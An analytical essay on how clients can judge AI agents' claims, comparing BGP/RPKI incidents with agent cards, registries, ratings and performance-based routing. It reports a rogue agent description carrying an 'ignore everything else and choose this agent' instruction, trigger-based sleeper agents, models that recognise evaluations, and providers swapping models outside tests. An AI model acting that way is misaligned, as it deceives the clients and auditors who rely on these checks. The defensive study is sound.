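BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs a longer series of hijacks from public archives. From 10 June to 7 July 2026, two networks, AS402425 and AS198474, announced thirteen /24 blocks that belonged to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, and gave their own numbers as the origin. None of the thirteen blocks had an authorisation, so the verdict was "not found" each time. The median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes.

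Origin validation can catch this kind of false claim if the holder of the address block has signed an authorisation. By November, authorisations covered 12 of the 13 blocks and would have made the same announcements invalid.

From 19 July, the false routes listed the carriers' real AS numbers as the origin, and only the next link was false. AS402425 appeared in the path as if it were a provider to China Unicom or, later, China Mobile. Origin validation gives the same result for these routes as for genuine ones, because the origin is correct. The first six affected prefixes contained about 1.44 million addresses, but only one of the networks that supply the archive reported the false routes to them. A snapshot from 1 August showed 1,294 affected prefixes. The number later fell to 76, and the false paths disappeared after 14 October.

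Origin validation had not blocked the earlier announcements, so filtering would explain the change of method only if the carriers had started signing their routes by July. The archives can't show how much traffic the false paths attracted.

BGPKIT initially missed the second phase and concluded that the campaign ended on 7 July, because it had searched for the two networks only as origins. It found the rest when it searched for their numbers anywhere in a path. Origin validation also checks only the origin, so a monitor built around it may miss the same hijacks. If the Chinese carriers had published signed lists of their providers, any network that used ASPA would have detected the false links.

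### Harmful authorisations from a stolen account

Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, lost much of its incoming traffic for several hours on 3 January 2024, although nobody had announced a false route. An intruder had used a weak, leaked password to log in to its account at RIPE NCC, and could then sign authorisations for the operator's addresses. Cartwright-Cox notes that the account had no second login step and that RIPE NCC did not require one.

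According to APNIC, the changes made that morning did little damage. Some of the new authorisations named a different network, AS49581, as the rightful origin. Where a correct authorisation also existed, the false one had no effect, because a route needs only one matching authorisation to be valid.

At about 14:20 UTC, the intruder signed false authorisations for two very large blocks. More than a thousand of Orange España's genuine routes did not match these authorisations, so they became invalid. Backbone carriers that enforced the check stopped carrying many of these routes, and the number of the operator's routes in global circulation fell from around 9,200 to 7,400. Service began to recover just before 18:00, after engineers regained the account and signed correct authorisations.

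The carriers handled the signed records correctly. The damage grew with the number of networks that enforced the check, and that number was still rising. On the day of the outage, Deutsche Telekom announced that it would start rejecting invalid routes too.

According to APNIC's article, RPKI was no more to blame than a router would be if someone stole its password. That is fair about the cause, but a stolen router password gives an intruder control of one operator's equipment, while the stolen registry account changed how carriers worldwide treated Orange España. Agent registries could create the same risk. If every client automatically drops agents whose records fail a check, anyone who takes over the account that signs those records can remove an honest agent everywhere at once.

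Orange España had never used its account to create an authorisation before that day. If correct authorisations had already existed, the false ones would have been harmless, at least until the intruder revoked the correct ones.

Cartwright-Cox found that routes took longer to return after the attack than they had taken to disappear. The emergency authorisations also had maximum lengths that were too strict, which left over a thousand specific routes invalid until 8 January. This caused no further outage, because valid routes for the larger blocks carried the traffic. Cartwright-Cox points out that any operator can override signed records on its own equipment, by ignoring a false authorisation or adding a correct one. But the operator has to know that the record is false, even though its signature makes it look genuine.

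### Agents that looked beyond a valid verdict

None of the people behind these incidents broke the cryptography. Signing has made it harder for a careless false announcement to spread across the world, which is valuable because such accidents used to do a lot of damage. A deliberate attacker can still use addresses that no authorisation covers, announce routes that an overly broad authorisation allows, forge the path or steal the account that signs. A network that takes "valid" to mean "trustworthy" is exposed to the last three.

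Pereira, Sherry and Thaker (2026), in *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane*, tested whether AI agents make this mistake. They built a simulated network in which a language model administered each organisation's system. The agents could run commands and message their neighbours. The researchers gave each agent a short description of its organisation's goals and did not tell it about the attack they had planned.

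The researchers then recreated the Celer Bridge hijack. A small network announced a specific block of AWS's addresses, with a path that passed origin validation. Agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B, an old open model, treated the valid result as sufficient and accepted the route. Those running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and GLM 5.2 rejected it. They noticed that some supporting entries in the Internet Routing Registry were unverified, and thought it implausible that such a small network would connect directly to AWS and carry its traffic. AWS's agent also denied authorising the entry that the small network relied on.

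GPT 5.5's agent noted that RPKI had confirmed only the route's origin and prefix length, not that the small network could carry traffic for AWS. It kept using the validated route for the larger block and asked AWS for stronger proof. This was probably the best decision available, since waiting did no harm while a good route existed.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one scenario based on a well-known incident, which may have appeared in the newer models' training data. The test also included no genuine new route for comparison, so it doesn't measure how often such sceptical agents would turn away honest networks. Distrusting small networks would have helped against this hijacker, but it would also put every legitimate newcomer at a disadvantage.

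The strongest evidence came from AWS, which could deny the claim because it held the addresses. An agent router usually can't check a claim of competence this way, because a task such as summarising contracts has no rightful holder.

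## Surveys of agent registries, signatures and ratings

Few agents publish a card on the open web. *We Have All the Cards* reports that a search of 36.1 million Internet domains found 310 valid cards at A2A's standard location. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 20,185 hosts from a catalogue of APIs, where cards should be more common, and found cards at 65 providers. Fifteen of these providers still used the location from an older version of the protocol, where a current client wouldn't look.

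Only 10 of the 65 cards passed all of Lane's format checks, and 41 failed a basic one. The number of correctly formatted cards may be somewhat higher, because Lane counted a field called `supportedInterfaces` as a mistake, while *We Have All the Cards* lists it as required in version 1.0. Neither search could reach cards in private registries or company configuration files.

Two people independently classified the 310 cards from the larger search and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, claimed 94.7% accuracy, and stated that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for such work. The readers judged only the text, so a plain, specific and false claim of competence would have looked benign to them. They found dubious wording in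 9% of the cards, but the share with false claims is unknown.

Language models did the same screening with very uneven results. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 dubious cards and 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 dubious cards but also 129 benign ones, so a registry that relied on it would turn away almost half of its honest applicants.

The public registry of MCP tool servers is much larger. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026. None of these records contains a description of the server's tools, because the registry's format has no place for one. Agents get the descriptions from the server itself, so the operator of a remote server can presumably rewrite them without changing the registry entry. About 36% of the version records list a remote address.

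In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with a client, and 150 never started. Two thirds of the servers in a hand-picked list worked, so studies of well-known servers probably give too favourable a picture. The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a serious error in its formal schema.

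### What marketplace descriptions leave out

Yu and colleagues, who ran the planner experiments, also sampled 32,000 agent descriptions from OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze and Baidu's Wenxin. They used a language model to check each description for the four kinds of information their DescGuard defence keeps: what the agent does, what input it accepts, what output it returns and what limits apply to its use.

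| | GPT Store | Coze | Wenxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions sampled | 20,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Don't state what the agent does | 14.30% | 24.64% | 9.40% |
| Don't state what input it needs | 89.73% | 90.29% | 93.53% |
| Don't state any limit on its use | 95.29% | 94.61% | 98.65% |
| Contain text outside the four kinds | 23.35% | 36.49% | 33.42% |

Roughly three quarters or more of the descriptions on each marketplace also left out the output. This is understandable, because the descriptions are for people who browse a catalogue and then type into a chat window, but it causes problems when a planner reads the same text. In Wang's tests of tool listings, models avoided unsuitable tools most reliably when the listing stated a clear limit. About 95% or more of the marketplace descriptions state none.

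The text outside the four kinds ranges from claims with no bounds to remarks addressed to a planner. The survey gives one combined share for all of this text, so it can't show how many providers were trying to influence a planner and how many were just advertising. The shares also depend on how the language model sorted the descriptions.

### 173,000 registered agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026.

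| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
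| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An ERC-8004 registration is a blockchain token that can link to a file stored elsewhere describing the agent and its services. Most of the 173,473 registrations are little more than reserved names. The study's abstract describes the services of the remaining 3% to 15% as live, but the analysis counted services listed in the files, so the share that would answer a request may be smaller.

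Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of that chain's total. Across the three chains, 98,702 agents had a usable description, but only 14,530 of the descriptions were distinct. The same sentence about an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" described 49,187 agents.

Bulk registration isn't necessarily deceptive, because some platforms register identities for their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. Still, a client that searched this registry by description would find tens of thousands of identical claims, most with no service behind them.

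### Ratings without transactions

Anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators can rate the agent, even without having used it. A rating may link to a file with proof of payment or a task identifier, but hardly any do. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent the kind of transfer used by x402, a payment system for agents, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Even they may have paid someone other than the agent they rated. But a customer who used a free service or paid in another way wouldn't have sent such a transfer, so the lack of one doesn't prove that a rating is fake.

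The scores have no common scale. Reviewers choose their own labels, and the scores include ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no checks and revenue in dollars. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, average scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05). If the ratings measured competence, the same agent should have scored about equally well on both.

A rating can also be almost any number, positive or negative, and the registry's own summary function returns a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one new rating of

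(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the mean to any target *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to 0.

A ceiling of 100 would prevent such extremes, but an attacker could still raise a score with repeated top ratings. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ* takes *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two perfect ones to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each chain needed only one, which costs about a quarter of a cent on Base.

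They compare this cost with what agents earn. Agents on Base with identifiable payments had received a median total of $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. The ratio is only a loose guide, because past income does not measure what an attacker would gain by changing a score, and the study did not test whether clients choose agents by these scores.

The standard's specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and the summary function requires each client to list the reviewers to count. The client must therefore know which reviewers to trust, but the services that were supposed to rate reviewers don't exist yet. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean instead of an average. That would stop a lone attacker, but a median fails once false ratings outnumber honest ones.

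### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs a first deposit to pay its fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first deposit back from account to account and flagged groups of reviewers whose deposits led back to the same source. They also merged groups from different chains when the same address had funded reviewers in each.

Shared funding is a reasonable clue that one person runs the accounts, but not proof. Many strangers may first fund their accounts from the same cryptocurrency exchange, and a platform may fund its users' accounts. The study excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funding sources, but it doesn't mention excluding exchange accounts or testing the method on known cases. The method can also miss fraud, because a careful attacker could fund each account from a different source.

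Some groups of reviewers look automated. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73% of these reviewers' scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found the Base group with a separate check because their main method leaves out smart contracts.

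The payment records are a reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and the method flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%. It flagged the same share of ratings that had no evidence at all, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign that a declared payment means little. But they traced the payment codes in 669 ratings to transfers, almost all into a shared escrow account. Only 57 of the ratings with a declared payment were not flagged, so about 600 of the flagged ratings must refer to real payments. Either someone paid for jobs to make the ratings look genuine, or the method flagged ratings from real customers.

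The flagged ratings didn't always raise the agents' scores, either. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The Ethereum result fits paid or self-made praise. On BNB Smart Chain, a testing service that rated agents from several accounts might leave a similar pattern. The flagged shares are therefore better evidence that few independent people write these ratings than that most reviewers are dishonest. The difference may hardly matter to a client, since ratings from twenty accounts with one owner give only one person's opinion.

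### What a signature on an agent card proves

A2A lets a provider sign its agent card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the provider first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, and then signs it. The client rebuilds the same form, fetches the provider's public key from an address given with the signature, and uses the key to check the signature against the rebuilt form. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the content.

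Signing protects clients against altered or replaced agent cards. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to an open-source framework for building agents, explains that such a card could send a client's tasks to another address, omit a login requirement or list skills the agent doesn't have. The client must also check that the key belongs to the provider it expects. Otherwise an impostor could sign a false card with its own key and supply that key's address.

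According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), signing cards is optional in A2A, and the specification recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present. An attacker could therefore delete a card's signature, and a client that checks only the signatures it finds would accept the card. Louck and colleagues found serious integrity flaws in another agent protocol, ACP, and traced them to optional signatures. Neither of the two searches for A2A cards reports how many were signed, but signatures seem to be rare, since an audit of 17 public cards found none.

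A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued exactly this text, but not that the text is true. The provider in Mittal's contract example could have signed its card, and the planner would then have had an authentic copy of a false claim. The signature would also stay valid if the provider later switched to a weaker model.

AGNTCY offers a stronger form, the Agent Badge, in which an issuer signs a credential containing the whole card. AGNTCY notes that verifying a badge shows where it came from, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the issuer.

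*Cartograph* (2026) proposes that the operator of the discovery system generate and sign its own description of each tool server, using the publisher's text at most as a hint. This should remove much of the sales language that swayed models in the experiments. But the operator's signature only confirms who wrote the description. Unless the operator has tested the tool, the description may repeat the publisher's false claim in neutral words.

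### Why competence can't be signed like an address

In RPKI, the registry that certifies who holds a block of addresses also assigns that block, so its record is right almost by definition. No signature on an agent card can have this advantage, because nobody assigns an ability such as summarising contracts. A certificate of competence has to report a measurement, which can be wrong even if the certifier is honest.

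A signed address record also rules out conflicting claims to the same addresses. Once the hospital in the earlier example had signed an authorisation, the foreign company's announcement became invalid. But if a certifier confirms that one agent summarises contracts well, that does not make any other agent's claim to the same skill less plausible. Uncertified agents correspond at most to routes with the verdict "not found", which network operators accept. Clients would have a similar reason to consider uncertified agents, since hiring only certified ones would exclude every newcomer.

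Competence also varies with the task. Mittal imagines an agent that is right about 91% of the time on indemnification clauses, but less often when the document exceeds roughly 8,000 tokens. A client with a longer contract would need a different figure, and a client with employment contracts might need a new test. The figure can also change overnight, because a provider can replace its model without telling anyone. When a block of Internet addresses is transferred, by contrast, the registry takes part and can update its record.

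A public ledger doesn't solve the problem of false capability claims. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blockchain can preserve identities, ratings and payment records but can't determine whether a model's reasoning is correct.

Some claims on an agent's card resemble an address record. A company can confirm that it runs an agent, and a model's vendor could confirm which model the agent uses. These facts help a client decide whom to hold responsible, but they are weak evidence of competence. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, proof that the model labels were genuine made harmful outcomes slightly worse.

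### Certificates from third parties

If competence has to be measured, an independent tester could do it once for many clients. Mittal wants this tester to act more like a notary than a judge, running a public test and signing a full transcript that anyone could reproduce. Its certificate would name the test, its date and size, and the agent's version, and would expire after a set time, such as thirty days.

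Test size limits how precisely a score measures an agent's accuracy. If an agent gets 91% of 200 test questions right, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 87% to 95%. A provider could also run the test ten times and publish only the best result, which would typically raise the score by about three percentage points without improving the agent.

Mittal proposes that certifiers record their certificates in a public log that nobody can edit, following Certificate Transparency, the system that made website certificates public after certificate authorities proved unreliable. A log makes an invented result easier to catch, but it stops providers from hiding bad attempts only if certifiers must record those too. It also can't reveal whether a certifier picked questions that suit its customer.

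If the questions in a repeatable test are public, a provider can train its model on the answers, or recognise the test and switch to a stronger model while it runs. Keeping the questions secret would help, but then outsiders couldn't repeat the test. A repeat may also give a different result because the provider has updated its model, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the certifier cheated.

Certifiers could also put down a deposit, which they would lose to a harmed client if an audit showed that they had inflated a result. If the deposit is $10,000 and auditors repeat 5% of tests, one false certificate costs the certifier $500 on average, so a bribe would have to exceed that, leaving aside the damage to the certifier's future business. But the certifier can lose the deposit only once. If the same deposit covers a hundred false certificates, the expected loss falls to about $99 each, and a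 much smaller bribe is enough. Deposits would therefore have to grow with the number of certificates and the value of the work that depends on them.

The provider will probably pay for the test, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Mittal proposes that clients compare several certifiers, check their predictions against actual results, and discount certifiers that promise too much. Clients who distrust all certifiers could still run their own tests, which would be less efficient but would not leave them unprotected. Mittal concedes that collusion can be profitable until clients have seen enough results, and that some abilities are too expensive to test twice. Comparing certifiers also requires clients to tell good work from bad, and those who can do so have the least need for a certifier.

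ERC-8004 includes a Validation Registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three chains.

### No count of the damage

None of these surveys measured how often a false claim led a client to a bad result. Xiong and colleagues leave financial losses and other harm to future work. The people who labelled the 310 agent cards did not test the agents, and Afsar checked whether servers start and follow the format, but not whether their answers are right.

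To estimate the rate of harm, we would need to know how many tasks clients delegated, how often a false claim decided which agent they chose, and how much they lost compared with using the agent they would otherwise have picked. Public registries record none of this, and they give little idea of how much each entry influences clients' choices. A single false card in a busy private registry could affect every task of a certain kind, and so do more harm than thousands of false ratings that nobody reads. Companies that run large agent routers are in the best position to measure the harm, since they could check a random sample of finished work against the claims that led to each agent being chosen.

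## Trials of routing by tested performance

A router can give every agent tasks with known answers and choose by the results instead of by the agents' claims, so an agent gains nothing from a false description. But the client needs enough test tasks to tell good agents from lucky ones, and the results have to predict performance on later work.

### How many test tasks are enough

According to Mittal, such screening requires no more than one extra test call for each new pairing of provider and task. But one call is poor evidence of ability, because the weak providers in Mittal's simulation succeed 55% of the time and so would pass more often than not.

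If an agent has to get five tasks right in a row, and its results are independent, a weak provider passes with a probability of 0.55⁵, or about 5%. But a strong one, which succeeds 92% of the time, passes with a probability of only 0.92⁵, or 66%, so the client would turn away a third of the good agents. Forgiving one mistake lets in nearly all of them, along with a quarter of the weak ones. Only a longer test reduces both errors:

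| Test tasks | Pass mark | Weak agents that pass | Strong agents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 92% |
| 5 | 5 | 5% | 66% |
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 10% | 96% |
| 15 | 12 | 4% | 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 2% | 98% |

A client needs at least 15 tasks to keep both error rates below 5%. Agents with closer success rates take many more tasks to tell apart, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. With the same 5% limits, a client needs about 220 tasks to distinguish an agent that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 92% of the time, and about 2,200 to distinguish 90% from 92%.

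These figures assume a single candidate that takes the test once. If fifty weak agents each take the strict five-task test, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. A provider that can keep registering under new names would need about twenty attempts on average to pass. Similar tasks also provide less evidence than independent ones, because an agent that misreads one contract will probably misread another based on the same template.

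### Choosing agents without reading about them

Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, built a router called ANTAP (Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker). DescGuard and structured listings remove persuasive wording but can leave a false claim of skill in place, whereas ANTAP ignores descriptions altogether. It works in four steps:

1. Every agent answers the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam for language models. It scores +1 on a question if its answer is right and it used no unauthorised tool, and −1 otherwise.
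2. An embedding model converts each question into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning.
3. For each agent, ANTAP fits 768 weights. Multiplying a question's numbers by these weights and adding up the products should come close to the agent's score on that question.
4. When a new task arrives, ANTAP computes the same sum for each agent and sends the task to the agent with the highest one.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how legal a task is and one for how mathematical. A question about a contract might be (0.9, 0.1). An agent with weights of 0.8 and −0.3 would get a sum of 0.69, and an agent with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would get 0.18, so the first would receive the task. (Real embeddings have no such readable labels.)

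The third step is a ridge regression. The weights of all the agents form the matrix

*W* = *Y*(*QQ*ᵀ + *λI*)⁻¹*Q*,

where *Q* holds the embeddings of the questions, *Y* the agents' scores, and *λ* is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Everything after *Y* depends only on the questions, so the system computes it once. To add an agent, the operator needs only that agent's scores and one multiplication.

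The researchers tested ANTAP on four honest agents and a rogue one, whose description contained an instruction to ignore everything else and choose that agent. They compared ANTAP with the description-based router in AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, and with EmbedLLM, which, like ANTAP, chooses agents by embeddings and past results.

| | ANTAP | EmbedLLM | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
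| Rogue agent chosen, exam questions | 0.2% | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| Rogue agent chosen, reasoning puzzles | 0.4% | 0.9% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy, exam questions | 65.1% | 46.3% | 12.3% |

EmbedLLM resisted the rogue description almost as well, so most of the protection probably comes from not reading descriptions. The AutoGen router ran on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and a stronger model might have been misled less often.

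The rogue agent was also easy for ANTAP to avoid because the researchers made it fail every question. A competent agent trying to read the client's contracts would do well on the benchmark and win tasks on merit.

A similar doubt applies to the tests with sleeper agents, which misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. ANTAP chose them for at most 2.4% of the triggered questions, while AutoGen chose them for at least 73%. But half of ANTAP's calibration questions contained the trigger, which an operator would not normally know. When those questions were left out of calibration, ANTAP still chose the sleepers at most 4.6% of the time, but mainly because they got only about a third of ordinary questions right, compared with 71% for the best honest agent. A skilled sleeper with an unknown trigger might well be chosen.

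ANTAP did much worse in the test where the researchers changed the user's requests. They used harmful requests, which the router should send to an agent that refuses. Before any attack, ANTAP sent 54.55% of them to an agent that complied, according to the paper's table, or 64.77%, according to its text. The researchers then added to each request up to 16 tokens chosen with full knowledge of the router. ANTAP's failure rate stayed between 55% and 63%, while EmbedLLM's rose from 64% to over 86%. The attack had little effect on ANTAP, but ANTAP was already failing on most of these requests, perhaps because it had only 32 harmful requests for calibration.

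All of this assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the benchmark, the scoring or the embedding model. The calibration and main test questions also came from the same shuffled set, so the results don't show how well exam scores would predict other work, such as summarising contracts.

### Giving agents measured profiles of their peers

Unlike ANTAP, *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let the language model choose where to send subtasks, and tested whether better information would improve its choices. Eleven models from seven vendors worked on research questions, simulated customer service and function calls, and each could hand subtasks to any of the other ten. The researchers first used a fifth of the tasks to measure how often each model succeeded at seven skills. They then counted how often a delegating model picked the peer with the best measured record for the skill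 needed.

| What the delegating model could read about its peers | Best peer chosen |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on vendors' claims and public leaderboards | 7.5% |
| Two language models' summaries of the peers' earlier work | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, included in the prompt | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, available only on request | 29.5% |

Models chose peers less well from profiles based on public claims than from names alone, while letting them look up measured success rates doubled how often they chose the best peer. But the researchers defined the best peer by those same rates, so part of this gain only shows that the models followed what they read. Some of the rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.7's profile gave 82% for following company policy, based on 9 successes in 11 tasks, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

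The better choices did not improve the final results. When the models could look up measured rates, average success stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the names-only condition on all three benchmarks. One reason is that the models rarely delegated. With names only, they delegated 0.41 times per task on the research questions and less often elsewhere, and they delegated even less when they could look up profiles. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise success by 15 to 31 points. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the best peer takes over the whole task and succeeds at the rate in its profile.

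*Partial Routing* (2026) goes further by instructing a lead model to delegate by default when a cheaper worker has a good record. On web page markup and styling, worker and lead both averaged 7.2 out of 10 over four builds, and the worker cost a tenth as much. The worker's scores ranged from 4 to 9 and the lead's from 6 to 9, so delegating carries some risk of a worse build despite the equal averages.

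No peer in *DecisionBench* made false claims about itself, so the experiment shows how models use measured profiles but not how much those profiles would help against a peer that did. Such a peer would probably do less damage where models rarely delegate, whatever they read about their peers.

### Comparing behaviour with the agent card

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to what its card declares. For an agent whose card lists current weather by city, AgentTrust generates requests that fit the card ("What's the weather in Paris?"), requests clearly outside it (scheduling a meeting), and near misses (how much snow Boston got last winter).

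A language model rates each response for compliance from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's logs, AgentTrust also compares the response with the tools the agent used. For example, an agent might call a tool it never declared and then politely refuse to schedule a meeting, and the text alone would look fine. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero. An answer loses half its score if the agent used a declared tool on a request outside its scope, and all of its score if the agent answered a weather question from memory instead of looking it up.

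These checks test scope more than competence. The provider in Mittal's contract example summarised the clauses it had offered to summarise, so it could pass them even though its summary was wrong. AgentTrust builds its test from a card the provider writes, and an outside provider would rarely share its logs.

Red Hat says violations cluster around near misses but reports no success rates. It also warns that a language model that judges agents may share their blind spots. The tool covers only single exchanges so far and finds violations after they happen. An agent with dozens of rarely used tools would be harder to assess, because the test requests may not trigger every legitimate tool.

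### A different model after the test

A provider can pass a test and then replace its model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often commercial model services change without notice. They sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave for its first output token. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something behind the service has changed.

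They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes are spread evenly over time, the chance that a service changes before its test result expires is about 7% for a result valid for thirty days and 58% for one valid for a year. Rates varied from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. The method can detect that a service has changed but not whether it has become worse. It works only where providers reveal token probabilities, which they did for 23% of reachable services on the OpenRouter marketplace.

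Some substitutions greatly reduce accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 model services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These resellers don't disclose where they get their access, so their failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary providers.

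A model's preferences among tools, which can let a listing win tasks unfairly, can also reveal which model it is. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offered models several tools that did the same job and recorded which ones they picked. With 1,000 choices per model, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of models. When an honest provider had added its own instructions to the model, the test raised a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 53% and 67% for two text-based tests. The tester needs a trusted copy of the claimed model for comparison.

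A provider may also use the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, and detected low rates of substitution with few queries. For an agent, a change of tools could look much like a change of model, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that outside tests can't always tell the two apart. The distinction matters little for routing, since either change makes the old test results doubtful.

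### Good behaviour only under test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could compare incoming requests with known benchmark questions, send the matches to the advertised model and use a cheaper one for everything else. The provider could recognise Chauvin and colleagues' prompt, the letter "x", just as easily.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a real case of this kind. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements before the regulators could find them.

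Small changes can be enough to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a provider can hide a one-point difference in how a model treats two groups by altering just 2 of 400 answers. To catch this, an auditor can include *k* questions to which it already knows the model's ordinary answers. If the provider alters *m* of *n* answers, and each check question goes unrecognised with probability *q*, the chance of detection is

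1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With 20 check questions that the provider can't recognise, the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting tampering if the provider alters 2 of 400 answers, and over 99% if it alters 100. If the provider recognises every check question, *q* is zero and the auditor detects nothing.

Their protocol forces a cheating provider to alter more answers. The provider must answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor then uses cryptography to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. The researchers tested this on fairness audits, not on agents. A provider could still use a stronger model for the whole set, so the auditor would have to compare some answers with those the provider gives ordinary customers.

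The model may also notice that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual.

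Most of this research concerns safety, where a model that notices a test can choose to behave well. Noticing a test of competence might make an agent try harder, but it can't give the agent skills it lacks. The provider is probably a bigger danger to competence tests than an agent that notices them.

### Leaked tasks and answers that are hard to check

ANTAP's test questions are public, so providers could train their agents on them. *DecisionBench* reuses existing tasks, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data.

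One remedy is to generate new tasks for each test. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) does this to check whether the other party is an AI agent at all, and its method can be public because every session gets a fresh challenge. Another remedy is to check how an agent reached its answer. In most of its tasks, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) hides a distinctive value that an agent can obtain only through the correct sequence of calls. An agent can't pass with a leaked answer alone, though it might still memorise the sequence.

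Checking can go wrong even when a task has a definite answer. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checking programs of several benchmarks by feeding them solutions of known quality. A reference solution should pass, while doing nothing or leaving out a step should fail. The audit found defects in the official programs.

For open-ended work, a client can sometimes test an agent with a task built around facts the client controls. It could write a contract that specifies who indemnifies whom, then check only whether the summary gets that point right. This would catch Mittal's weak summariser, but not an agent that gets the parties right and leaves out an important exception. Mittal accepts that a protocol may be unable to solve the problem where no credible test exists.

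### What testing costs

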